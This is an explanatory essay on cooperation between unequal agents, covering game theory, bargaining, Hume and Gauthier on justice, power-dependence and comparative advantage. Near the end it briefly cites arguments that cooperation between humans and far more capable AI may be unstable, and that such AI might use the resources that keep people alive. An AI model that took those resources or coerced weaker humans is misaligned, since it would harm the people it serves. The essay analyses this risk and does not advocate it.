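# Why unequal agents cooperate: trust, mutual need and the cost of conflict

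## What makes two agents unequal, and how does game theory describe their dealings?

Political philosophers, economists, international relations scholars and biologists have long studied cooperation between unequal agents, which may be people, firms, states or animals. One agent could take what it wants from the other, or manage without it, yet it often trades, keeps its word and leaves the other's property alone. Most employers, for example, pay wages at the end of the month, after the work is done, and most large states leave most of their small neighbours intact. Exceptions are frequent and sometimes terrible, so cooperation needs explaining as much as they do.

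Much of the explanation uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of the players, the moves open to each, and each player's payoff from each result. The payoff is a number representing how much the player wants that result, and it can include concern for others as well as greed.

### Kinds of inequality

The most obvious inequality between two agents is in force. An agent has more force if it can hurt the other, or seize what the other holds, while losing less than the other would by doing the same in return. Agents can also differ in how much they need each other, and the stronger one may have the greater need. A landowner with armed men faces ruin without harvesters in August, while the harvesters can walk to the next estate. Dependence on a particular partner also varies with how easily that partner can be replaced.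 A shopkeeper who cannot open without staff, but can hire new staff by Friday, depends heavily on labour but hardly at all on any one assistant.

Patience is the ability to wait. In a strike, both sides know that a company with enough cash for six months can wait longer than workers who can cover only two weeks of rent.

Agents can also be unequal in what they know. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) distinguish two things that one side in a conflict may know and its rival may not: how much it would mind fighting, and how well it would fight. Not knowing how well a rival would fight is the greater obstacle to peace. If both sides agree on who would probably win, they can divide the prize in proportion to strength, and each will prefer its share to a war. If they disagree, a weak side gains by posing as a strong one, and no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

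An agent can be ahead in one of these respects and behind in another. The stronger party is the one more able to get its way, by force or by doing without the other. The weaker party can counter with leverage, which is the ability to withhold something the stronger party needs or to harm it.

### Two games

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Everyone driving on the left is an example. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the players.

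The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case of a bad equilibrium. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, of the American military research institute RAND, experimented with it in 1950, and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also has a version closer to trade. Bill owns a blue cap, Rose a red one, and each likes the other's colour better, though two caps would be best of all. Each decides separately whether to hand over a cap. Whatever Rose does, Bill does better by keeping his, and she is in the same position. Both keep their caps, and both would rather have swapped. With numbers (the first in each cell is the first player's payoff):

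| Prisoner's dilemma | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players cooperate, each gets the reward, R (3). If both defect, each gets the punishment, P (1). If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff, T (5), and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S (0). The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S.

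Unequal players, such as a warlord and a farmer, can be in a prisoner's dilemma, because the required order of payoffs applies to each player separately and doesn't depend on comparing one player's payoffs with the other's. But if the warlord is strong enough to gain more from open conflict than from honest trade, his payoff from mutual defection (P) is higher than his payoff from mutual cooperation (R). The two players then no longer both prefer mutual cooperation, and the situation is a robbery rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

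The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a deer, any of whom could run off after a hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives a hare a payoff of 3 whatever the other hunter does, a shared stag 4, and a lone stag hunter nothing:

| Stag hunt | Second player hunts stag | Second player hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| First player hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
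| First player hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here cooperation is an equilibrium, since a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best by hunting stag too. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium. A hunter who thinks the other equally likely to do either expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and must be more than 75 per cent confident that the other will hunt stag before stag is the better choice. The players' interests hardly conflict, but they can still fail to cooperate because they don't trust each other. Baliga and Sjöström liken this to some wars, in which two states that both prefer peace attack because each fears that the other will strike first.

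### Meeting again

Most real dealings happen more than once, which gives a player something to lose by cheating. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma with no known last round. (If they knew the last round, each would defect in it, so neither would have a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start.) Both follow a plan of permanent retaliation, in which each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. Nash described this plan in comments on a draft of Flood's report.

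Whether the plan holds depends on the discount factor, written δ. It is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff next period is worth compared with the same payoff now. It can equally stand for the chance that there will be a next period, and the mathematics barely changes. A player who keeps cooperating gets R in every round:

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

A player who defects gets T once and P ever after:

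T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and so

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator is what a player gains today by cheating, and the denominator is the difference between a successful cheat's payoff and the payoff under punishment. For the numbers in the table, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham explain in *Discounted Repeated Games* that this means the players must care about tomorrow at least half as much as about today. In the cap trade, if each player values the other's cap at k times its own, the threshold is 1/k, so the more there is to gain from trade, the less patience it takes to keep the players honest. When the payoffs are unequal, each player has its own threshold, and both must meet theirs.

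Reaching the threshold makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Skyrms takes payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a 0.6 chance of another round, and compares permanent retaliation with always defecting. Two retaliators get 7.5 each, and a defector who meets a retaliator gets 7. Two defectors get 5 each, and a retaliator who meets a defector gets 4. Repetition has turned a problem of temptation into a problem of trust, known as a stag hunt. If the other player is equally likely to follow either plan, always defecting is still slightly better. With these payoffs and odds, retaliation becomes the better plan only when the chance of another round exceeds two thirds.

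Experiments support this. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects. For one set of payoffs, they estimated that 49 per cent of beginners would cooperate in the first round when another round was unlikely (a chance of about 0.1), and 62 per cent when it was likely (about 0.9). By the players' fifteenth repeated game, the estimates were 20 and 81 per cent, so the chance of another round mattered more once players had experience. Cooperation also fell as the loss from being the only cooperator grew, although the threshold does not include that player's payoff, S. Cooperation rates became high only where cooperating was worthwhile even for a player unsure of what the other would do. However, the two players in each pair faced the same payoffs, so these results cover only equal players.

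Permanent retaliation can also fail because two faithful cooperators never use the punishment, so either one gains by dropping it if keeping it ready has any cost. In *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026), where players care about their average payoff and each separate state of their plan has a small cost, this gain is enough to destroy the equilibrium. One remedy is to start with a few rounds of mutual defection and return to them after any breach, which keeps the punishment in use. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two such rounds are enough as long as each state costs no more than a third of a point.

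### Dividing the gains

So far each player has chosen between two moves, but unequal parties usually also have to settle an amount, such as a wage or the line of a border. Economists still start from the solution in Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). It begins with the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails, including any harm the other then does to it. A party's gain is whatever the deal gives it beyond that. Nash required that no other deal could make both parties better off, that parties in identical positions get identical amounts, that the units of measurement make no difference, and that removing options nobody would have chosen doesn't change the result. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two gains.

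If the parties can transfer payoffs one for one, as they can with money, the product of their gains is largest when the gains are equal. Without money, the gains can differ. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack have nine objects to barter, and the solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, each measured on his own scale.

Nash also assumed that the two parties are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences. These assumptions rule out several kinds of inequality. Where money can change hands, the only inequality left is in the disagreement point, which is what each party gets without a deal. Suppose the stronger party has 60 alone and the weaker has 15, and together they make 100.

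| If bargaining fails | Stronger then has | Weaker then has | Gain to share | Stronger gets | Weaker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each goes back to living alone | 60 | 15 | 25 | 72.5 | 27.5 |
| A quarrel costs the weaker 30 | 60 | −15 | 55 | 87.5 | 12.5 |

In the first row, the two sides have 25 to share, and each adds 12.5 to what it had. In the second row, the stronger party can do 30 worth of damage without losing anything itself. This threat lowers the weaker party's starting point to −15 and raises the gain from agreeing to 55. The weaker party adds half of that gain, 27.5, and ends with 12.5. Nobody fights, the two still produce the full 100, and the weaker party has good reason to sign, but it is 2.5 worse off than if it had never met the stronger party.

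The second deal fails the benchmark that Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, calls the no-interaction baseline, which is what each party would have had if the two had never met. Bargaining guarantees a party only its disagreement point. In Nash's first paper, the disagreement point is the same as the no-interaction baseline, because he considered only cases where neither side can affect the other without its consent. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) added threats, so the disagreement point and the baseline can differ. In *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977) let the result depend on both the status quo and the threat point, and got a class of solutions where Nash had one.

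The weaker party gives up half a point to the stronger for each point it would lose in a quarrel, and gets back half a point for each point the stronger would lose. It falls below its baseline once its loss exceeds the stronger party's by more than 25 points. This assumes that the stronger party would carry out its threat, which is easy to believe when it would lose nothing by doing so. For cases where it would lose something, Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem between parties who deal with each other repeatedly.

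The first row also assumes that the parties live on 60 and 15 while they have no deal. Perhaps they get those sums only if they walk away for good, and nothing while talks are stuck. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, discuss the difference and quote Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, who argued in 1989, with experiments in support, that a threat to leave counts only if leaving would bring more than the deal. On that view, the parties start from an even split of 50 each. The stronger party could get 60 by leaving, so the deal must give it 60, and the weaker party gets 40 instead of 27.5. Similarly, an employer who could hire someone else gains nothing by saying so unless the replacement would be a better bargain than the present worker.

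A version of the formula accounts for patience by giving the two gains unequal weights. If the stronger party's weight is 0.8, the 25 in the first row divides into 20 and 5, and the deal is 80 to 20. A more patient party gets more of each bargain, and in the repeated prisoner's dilemma patience also makes cheating a poor idea. Risk aversion affects the split too. In the model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), toughness always risks a breakdown, and the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share.

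The weaker party's 12.5 depends on the numbers chosen, and several things could change them. If a failed bargain would leave the stronger party with 40 instead of 60, either because it needs what the weaker party supplies or because it would lose 20 in a fight, the weaker party gets 22.5 and is better off than if the two had never met. Respected rights would rule out the threat of harm and restore the weaker party's 27.5. All these figures assume that the deal holds once the parties have made it, which requires a believable promise. Where keeping faith and cheating are both equilibria, as in the stag hunt, the parties need trust to reach the better one.

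## If justice rests on mutual advantage, do the strong owe the weak anything?

In the bargaining example, respect for rights was worth 15 points to the weaker party, but the figures showed no reason for the stronger party to give it. A long tradition in political philosophy holds that the reason is self-interest. On this view, called justice as mutual advantage, justice is a set of rules that people keep because each is better off when everyone keeps them. Its best-known proponents are Thomas Hobbes, David Hume (though scholars disagree about how well the label fits him) and, in the 1980s, David Gauthier. Each had to address the case of people so weak that others would gain too little from their good behaviour to treat them justly in return.

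### Hobbes on equality

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes began his account of life without government by claiming that people are nearly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but he argued that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. People are therefore equally vulnerable, which matters because a robber would lose far more by dying than he could gain by stealing. If a strong man gains 5 by taking his neighbour's harvest and values his life at 1,000, a 1 in 200 chance of being killed in revenge cancels the gain.

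Hobbes used this equality to explain why life without government is so dangerous. Nobody is safe, everyone has some hope of getting what he wants by force, and people attack first out of fear. The same equality explains why even the strongest would want peace and accept it on equal terms. If people were not equal after all, Hobbes wrote, those who think themselves equal would still make peace only on equal terms, so whoever wants peace must treat them as equals.

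The fallback covers a weaker party that is proud and can still make trouble. Hobbes accepted that it doesn't protect a party that can't. He wrote that if any man had possessed irresistible power, there would have been no reason for that man not to rule everyone else as he saw fit. Hobbes also based God's right to rule on irresistible power.

### Hume's powerless creatures

Hume considered the case of a party with no power. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he argued that justice, by which he mainly meant respect for property and promises, exists because it is useful. To show this, he imagined conditions in which it would have no use. If people could easily get everything they wanted, nobody would bother to divide it up. After a shipwreck, survivors may grab whatever keeps them afloat, no matter who owned it.

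Hume then imagined rational creatures living among us who were so much weaker in body and mind that they could not resist us or ever "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. They could own nothing that we wanted, since they would keep their possessions only by our permission. Hume reasoned that people with such secure power would lose nothing by using it, so rules to limit it would serve no purpose.

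Hume compared three real cases. He thought people plainly stand in this relation to animals. He wrote that Europeans were only "tempted" to imagine they stood in the same relation to the native peoples of America, which suggests he thought they were mistaken, and that they abandoned justice and even humanity in their treatment of them. But he did not pursue the case, and Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, finds it hard to know how Hume would have shown that the Europeans' conduct was unjust as well as inhumane. If it was unjust because native peoples could in fact resist, their claim to justice would have weakened with every defeat.

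Hume's last case is women. He wrote that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery and denied them all property. Men acting together always have the force to maintain this, he thought, yet women are commonly able to "break the confederacy" through charm and social skill, and so share in the rights of society. The passage is condescending, but its point about coalitions is serious. Men's power over women depends on men standing together, but each man also wants the goodwill of particular women, so women who could never defeat men as a group may still have leverage over them individually.

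The case of women may be the reason Hume wrote about equality. In the earlier *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he had named only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness as conditions of justice. But he had also included a chapter on the special duties of chastity that convention imposed on women. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, thinks writing it led him to ask whether women were really parties to the conventions that bound them.

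However, Hume may have had interdependence in mind rather than equal strength. Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, notes that plenty of animals are as strong as people. Hume also thought that human beings who could each survive and reproduce entirely alone would be just as incapable of justice. Cruise concludes that justice requires each side to be able to gain from dealing with the other. On this reading, justice covers a militarily weak people with something to trade but still excludes anyone whom nobody needs.

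The remaining source of obligation is humanity, which Sugden points out was more than optional kindness for Hume. Hume counted a father's care for his children and a rich man's help for the destitute as moral obligations, and the law in eighteenth-century Britain made every parish provide for its poor. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, is less reassured, because Hume himself thought that people's kindness seldom reaches far beyond their own circle, and because humanity leaves the stronger party to decide which of the weaker party's interests count. She takes an example from the philosopher Michael Ridge, in which space travellers carry a less advanced people off a dying planet against their will, sincerely believing they are doing good.

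Hume himself gave a reason to doubt that humanity will restrain the strong. In his 1752 essay on the populousness of ancient nations, excerpted in course notes from Pomona College, he remarked that people who grow up commanding slaves commonly show little humanity. If he was right, unchecked power weakens the sympathy that is supposed to restrain it, so humanity will be least reliable when the weak have no other protection.

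### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to show that self-interest alone would lead rational people to accept moral limits, without Hobbes's sovereign to enforce them. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, what he called a straightforward maximiser always takes the option with the higher payoff, and so defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, as long as the arrangement is roughly fair, and defects against everyone else. If people could read each other perfectly, two constrained maximisers would get 3 each, while a straightforward maximiser would get 1 against anyone. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser and then to keep agreements even when cheating would bring a higher payoff. Many critics doubt that a rational agent would still keep an agreement once the other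 side had done its part.

People can read each other only imperfectly, so Gauthier also worked out how well they would need to do it. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximisers in the population. Two of them who meet recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. One who meets a straightforward maximiser is taken in with probability q. In all other meetings both sides defect. With the letters T, R, P and S for the payoffs as before, the expected payoffs are:

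Constrained: P + rp(R − P) − (1 − r)q(P − S)

Straightforward: P + rq(T − P)

Constraint is at least as good a policy when

p/q ≥ (T − P)/(R − P) + (1 − r)(P − S) / [r(R − P)]

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a population divided equally between the two types, the right-hand side is 2.5, so constrained maximisers must recognise one another at least two and a half times as often as cheats fool them. If they recognise one another 80 per cent of the time and cheats fool them 30 per cent of the time, constrained maximisers average 1.65 and cheats 1.6. If cheats fool them 40 per cent of the time instead, constrained maximisers average 1.6 and cheats 1.8.

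The condition is harder for a stronger party to meet. Suppose it would get 2.5 from mutual defection instead of 1, because it can seize much of what it wants. The required ratio then rises from 2.5 to 10. The ratio grows without limit as the payoff from open conflict approaches the payoff from cooperation, and beyond that point the stronger party never gains by constraining itself. Gauthier acknowledged that among unequals, one party may benefit most by coercing the other, and that on his theory it would have no reason to refrain.

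When both sides do stand to gain, he added a condition on where bargaining may start. His proviso, adapted from John Locke, forbids a party to improve its position through dealings that leave the other worse off than it would have been in that party's absence. The comparison is with the no-interaction baseline, so the proviso would rule out the threat in the bargaining example.

Gauthier used a fable to explain why a stronger party would accept fair terms. Some slave owners free their slaves to save the cost of whips and overseers, on the understanding that the slaves will keep serving them. Without coercion, the former slaves see no reason to serve on those terms and stop. The owners can either pay for coercion indefinitely or offer terms that people would keep without it. This gives them a reason to be fair only if coercion is expensive. With the earlier figures, the threat is worth 15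 points to the stronger party, so it will prefer fair terms only if the threat takes more than 15 points to maintain.

Gauthier acknowledged that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022) quotes Peter Vallentyne, who also put children and future generations on the list. Vallentyne explained that none of these groups offers able adults any benefit beyond what the adults can obtain on their own. So a party has a place in Gauthier's bargain only if it can withhold what it supplies. A dairy cow is very useful, but it is left out because the farmer can take its milk without its consent.

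### The objection from exclusion

Hume and Gauthier hold that justice lapses when power is very unequal. Philosophers have objected to this since Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, and the best-known modern critics are Brian Barry, Allen Buchanan and Martha Nussbaum. The objection is that protecting the weak from the strong is one of the main purposes of justice, so a great inequality of power ought to make justice more urgent. What Hume and Gauthier call justice then seems to reflect who had the power to insist on being treated well.

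Zagorac reports that Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), pointed out that humans would themselves be the weaker creatures in Hume's example if they met a species with much more advanced technology. Anyone who thinks that such a species could wrong us by taking our planet must base justice on something other than our ability to fight back.

Buchanan (1990) contrasted justice as reciprocity with subject-centred justice, in which a person's claims rest on needs and capacities rather than contributions. He also argued that the ability to contribute depends partly on how a society organizes work. *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson 2022) gives an example: a person who cannot walk is disabled where buildings have stairs but not where they have ramps. The people who decide what to build therefore partly decide who can contribute. Eriksson adds that self-interested builders would put in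 ramps only if the extra contributions were worth more than the ramps cost.

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum traced the exclusion to a confusion between the people who make the rules and the people the rules are for. The two groups need not be the same. As Baier observes, children make no laws but can have rights under laws that adults agree on.

The complaint also applies to the terms that weaker parties get within the bargain. The political philosopher John Rawls said that "to each according to his threat advantage" is no conception of justice. The phrase describes a deal that the stronger party got by threatening harm.

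Gauthier trusted the theory over the intuition. He wrote that readers whose moral intuitions rebel should ask what weight those intuitions can have if morality is to be part of rational choice. This is a reasonable reply from someone asking what self-interest can support. It shows that self-interest would not lead anyone to honour the claims of the excluded, but not that the excluded have no claims. Barry, Buchanan and Nussbaum give reasons why the strong ought to protect the weak, and those reasons may be good and still not move a stronger party that is indifferent to them.

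### A game that protects the vulnerable

In *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, Peter Vanderschraaf (2011) tries to meet the objection without giving up mutual advantage. He argues that the critics assume a contribution requirement, under which only people who add to the gains from cooperation may share in them. He thinks the theory can do without this requirement, and offers a game to prove it.

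In Eriksson's account of the game, members of a community meet in changing pairs over an indefinite number of periods. A provider produces a good and decides how much of it to offer the partner. An active partner can refuse the offer and destroy the good, which gives even a selfish provider a reason to offer something. An inactive partner can do nothing. Chance assigns the roles, so a provider in one period may be an inactive partner in the next.

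Everyone starts out innocent. The rule is to offer half to any innocent partner, active or inactive, and nothing to a guilty one. A provider who gives an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty. Later providers then give her nothing, and active partners reject whatever she offers. A selfish provider shares with a helpless partner because others will punish her if she doesn't. If members are inactive often enough, everyone does better under this rule than if providers shared only with partners who could retaliate. Vanderschraaf also considered an unlucky member whose partner is inactive every time she is the provider. Even she gains from the rule if she is inactive more than about 29 per cent of the time.

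The arithmetic is easier to follow in a simpler game that Sugden uses to represent the same idea. It is based on a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, in which workmates held a collection for anyone too ill to work. Suppose there are ten workers and one of them, picked by chance, falls ill in each period. A contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 2 to the person who is ill. Some of the ten fall ill as often as the rest but can never contribute. The average gain per period to a worker who can contribute is:

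| Rule | If 2 of the 10 can never contribute | If 5 of the 10 can never contribute |
|---|---|---|
| No collections | 0 | 0 |
| Collect for anyone who is ill | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Collect only for those who can contribute | 0.7 | 0.4 |

In the case with two non-contributors, an able worker is ill one period in ten and then receives 14 from seven workmates, an average of 1.4 per period. He contributes 1 in each of the other nine periods, an average of 0.9, so his net gain averages 0.5 per period. Anyone who refuses to contribute loses his right to receive help until he next contributes. If refusing to help the two non-contributors carries the same penalty, a selfish worker will help them as long as the chance of another period is at least two thirds. He would keep 1 by refusing, but he might fall ill before he could contribute again and regain his right to help.

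So a rule that protects the permanently vulnerable can be an equilibrium and can leave everyone better off than having no rule. But if five out of ten people are non-contributors, the able workers lose more than they gain from it. Even with two, the able would do better still, with a payoff of 0.7, by leaving those two out, and this is Eriksson's main criticism. The result depends on assuming that able members cannot, or do not, single out the people who will never contribute, and that they will punish anyone who refuses to help those people. In practice it is usually easy to tell who is permanently and severely disabled. A group can sustain almost any behaviour with suitable punishments, and Vanderschraaf does not explain why self-interested people would choose these punishments.

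He criticised Gauthier for building property rights into the starting point of a bargain that was supposed to explain them, but Eriksson replies that he does something similar when he asks people to contribute only if they can.

Van Schoelandt separates three objections to mutual advantage: it cannot protect the vulnerable, it does not guarantee their protection, and it probably won't protect them. Vanderschraaf's game meets the first objection by showing that protection is possible. Van Schoelandt concedes the second and leaves the third to further research. Vanderschraaf worries that without a contribution requirement, the theory may require a society to extend the benefits of justice too widely, perhaps to embryos and some animals. But a model in which punishment could protect almost anyone is little help in predicting whom a society will protect.

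### Resentment and sympathy

People may adopt a rule that includes those who cannot contribute for reasons other than self-interest. Sugden suggests that once workmates have a collection going, it is a small step from "everyone who is well should contribute" to "everyone who is well should contribute if they can". They may also find it inhumane to turn away people who cannot pay in through no fault of their own. Self-interest then helps to sustain the wider rule. Eriksson offers an evolutionary explanation, in which keeping track of who was permanently disabled and who was only ill was never worth the trouble, so people came to feel that they should share with both.

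This is closer to the theory in Hume's *Treatise*. As Sugden reconstructs it, people first establish rules about property and promises out of self-interest, as conventions that each person follows because others do. In a large society, the harm from a single breach is too remote to restrain everyone. But bystanders share the feelings of the injured person, so they come to see keeping the rules as a duty. Sugden adds that people resent it when someone deliberately disappoints an expectation they had good reason to hold, and that others who follow the same rule sympathise with that resentment.

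Hume's weak creatures could not make their resentment felt on their own. In a society with established rules, a weaker party may not have to, if enough bystanders resent the injury on its behalf and the stronger party needs or fears them. This works only if the rule already covers the weaker party. Baier reads Hume as saying only that the powerless cannot rely on their superiors' conventions to protect them, so those conventions might still do so. Zagorac, drawing on Baier, adds that conventions can change. A group that finds a way to make its resentment felt can fight for better ones, and the stronger group may also decide that protecting it serves a wider public interest.

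### Reasons that move the strong

Vanderschraaf's later book, *Strategic Justice*, opens with two questions from Plato: what justice is, and why anyone should be just. *Justice & its motives* (Weithman, 2021) also takes them up. Vanderschraaf answered that justice consists of conventions, which people follow because each sees that doing so is in her interest. This explains the conduct of the strong only to the extent that following the conventions really is in their interest. The fear of being killed in the night, which Hobbes described, is a real motive, as are a slave owner's wish to stop paying overseers and a worker's fear of losing his workmates' help. But what the stronger party would gain by taking what it wants can outweigh any of these motives.

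Sympathy also explains some of what the strong do, since people look after children and the dying even when doing so leaves them worse off, but it is hard to predict how much they will give up for others. Gauthier's proviso explains restraint where the strong would lose more by coercion than they would gain, and elsewhere it is only a standard of fairness. The arguments of Barry, Buchanan and Nussbaum are about what the strong ought to do. They affect conduct when people accept them, as people sometimes have. A stronger party that rejects them will still refrain from coercing a weaker one if it needs something from the weaker party that it cannot take by force.

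## When does needing each other protect the weaker side?

A stronger party's need gives a weaker one more protection when the stronger party badly wants what the weaker one supplies and has few other ways to get it. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) builds a sociological theory of power on these two factors. The theory explains how a very useful party can still get a poor deal if the stronger party can easily find the same thing elsewhere.

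### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson thought it a mistake to call someone powerful without saying over whom, since the same person often dominates one acquaintance and gives way to another. He treated power as a property of a relationship. One party, A, depends on another, B, more heavily the more A wants what B can provide or withhold, and less heavily the more easily A could get it elsewhere, after allowing for the cost of switching. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome if it tried. Emerson's central claim ties each party's power to the other's dependence:

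Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

Power of B over A = dependence of A on B

The side that depends less on the other has the advantage. Two business partners who would both be ruined by a split have great power over each other, though neither dominates.

Emerson illustrated this with two children, A and B, who are each other's only playmates. They depend on each other equally, and he expected them to settle into rules such as taking turns. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. A now has another playmate, but B still has only A. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate their play and that B would agree to what A wanted more often. B loses power only because A can now do without B, even though B is as good company as before and A may like B just as much.

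B could recover by losing interest in playing, finding another friend, or making A value the friendship more, for instance by giving A the kind of prestige that groups give to members they can't do without. If B and the third child agreed to play with A only as a pair, as workers in a trade union agree to bargain together, A would again have no one else to play with.

Emerson expected imbalance to set off one of these corrections, because a party with an advantage tends to use it. Which one would depend on the circumstances, and some weaker parties have few options, such as workers in a town with a single employer and a ban on unions. Weaker parties may instead change their own values until the stronger party's demands hurt less, as Emerson suggested members of low castes sometimes do. This eases their distress but leaves them exposed to the next demand.

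The economist Albert Hirschman had already applied a similar idea to countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Whatever a country gains from trade, it would lose if the trade stopped. A large country can therefore gain influence by arranging its trade so that a stoppage would hurt its partners more than itself. Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany, which bought heavily from the small countries of south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's foreign trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's. Barry Eichengreen recalled in a 2026 column that other economists almost entirely ignored the book at first, and that its ideas have since returned under the name of geoeconomics.

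Bulgaria's gains from selling to Germany made it vulnerable. The weaker side's protection depends on how much the stronger side would lose if the relationship ended, so mutual benefit alone isn't enough.

### Trading with someone better at everything

David Ricardo showed in 1817 that a party who is worse at every task can still have something to offer in trade. Trade depends on comparative advantage, which means being able to produce something by giving up less of other things than the other party would.

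Suppose that in an hour the stronger party can make 100 machine parts or 50 meals, while the weaker party can make 1 part or 5 meals. The stronger party is a hundred times faster at making parts but only ten times faster at cooking. It gives up 2 parts for each meal it cooks, while the weaker party gives up only 0.2 of a part. Both therefore gain if the weaker party cooks and trades its meals to the stronger party for between 0.2 and 2 parts each.

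Say the stronger party wants 5 meals. To cook them itself, it would have to give up 10 parts. The weaker party can cook them in an hour, in which it would otherwise have made 1 part. The trade therefore creates a gain of 9 parts, and the price decides who gets it:

| Price of a meal, in parts | Weaker party's gain | Stronger party's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 1.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.9 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

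Comparative advantage doesn't determine which of these prices the two will settle on. Nash's solution gives 1.1, if a part is worth the same to both. Even at that price, the two sides don't depend on the trade equally. If it stopped, the stronger party could make up its loss of 4.5 parts in less than three minutes, while the weaker party would need four and a half hours. In Emerson's terms, the stronger party has a large advantage, which it could use to push down the price or demand something else.

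The weaker party is less protected if others can replace it. When a thousand people can cook and the stronger party needs only a hundred of them, those left out will offer to work for less, and the price will fall towards 0.2 of a part per meal. The cooks then gain almost nothing from the trade, although the stronger party still needs cooks. If a machine can produce meals for 0.1 of a part each, no price is acceptable to both sides. The cooks go back to making 1 part an hour, which is no worse than if they had never met the stronger party, provided it leaves them alone.

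The stronger party may not leave the weaker party alone, because people take up room. An hour of the weaker party's cooking is worth at most 10 parts to the stronger party. If the land and fuel that support the weaker party for that hour would bring the stronger party 12 parts in another use, the stronger party would gain by taking them, even if the meals were free. Scottish landlords made this kind of calculation during the Highland Clearances of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Many of the tenants they evicted could farm and pay rent, but the landlords could earn more from sheep.

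As with Gauthier's slave owners, the stronger party's choice between force and fair terms also depends on the resources force requires. At a price of 1.1, it gives 5.5 parts for an hour's cooking. If it could guard and feed a captive cook for 3 parts an hour, force would take fewer parts than trade.

This is consistent with Ricardo's result, which compares trade with no trade between parties who each keep what they have, and doesn't cover robbery. That limit matters in debates about AI. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans might keep a comparative advantage even over systems better than them at every valuable task. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, makes a similar case but concedes that it could fail if the energy that keeps people alive could be used to make more AI instead.

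### Trade and peace between states

Montesquieu claimed in 1748 that commerce makes people gentle. The modern version of the argument is that war interrupts trade, so states with more trade to lose should be slower to fight. Political scientists have tested this by recording whether each pair of states had a militarised dispute in each year, meaning a threat, display or use of military force.

In *The Kantian Peace*, Oneal and Russett (1999) studied disputes between states from 1885 to 1992. They found fewer disputes between states that were economically interdependent, between democracies, and between states that belonged to the same international organisations. Disputes were also rarer where one state was far more powerful than the other. This last result does not show that powerful states treat weak ones well, since a weak state that gives in to every demand will also have few disputes.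 Such studies count disputes but do not record what the weaker side conceded to avoid them.

Katherine Barbieri had found nearly the opposite in *Economic Interdependence* (1996). Her data covered 14,341 pair-years between 1870 and 1938, with 270 disputes and 14 wars. After allowing for shared borders, democracy, alliances and relative strength, she found that extensive interdependence made disputes more likely. She found no effect on wars, but with so few wars in the data, even a substantial effect would have been hard to detect.

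Part of the disagreement comes from how the two sides measured dependence. Oneal and Russett compared the trade between two countries with national income, and Barbieri compared it with each country's total foreign trade. A country that trades only with its neighbour, and whose trade equals 2 per cent of its income, is 2 per cent dependent by the first measure and 100 per cent dependent by the second. National income is the better guide to how much a country would miss the trade, though neither measure shows how easily it could find another supplier. A country can usually buy wheat elsewhere, but may have only one source for a particular medicine.

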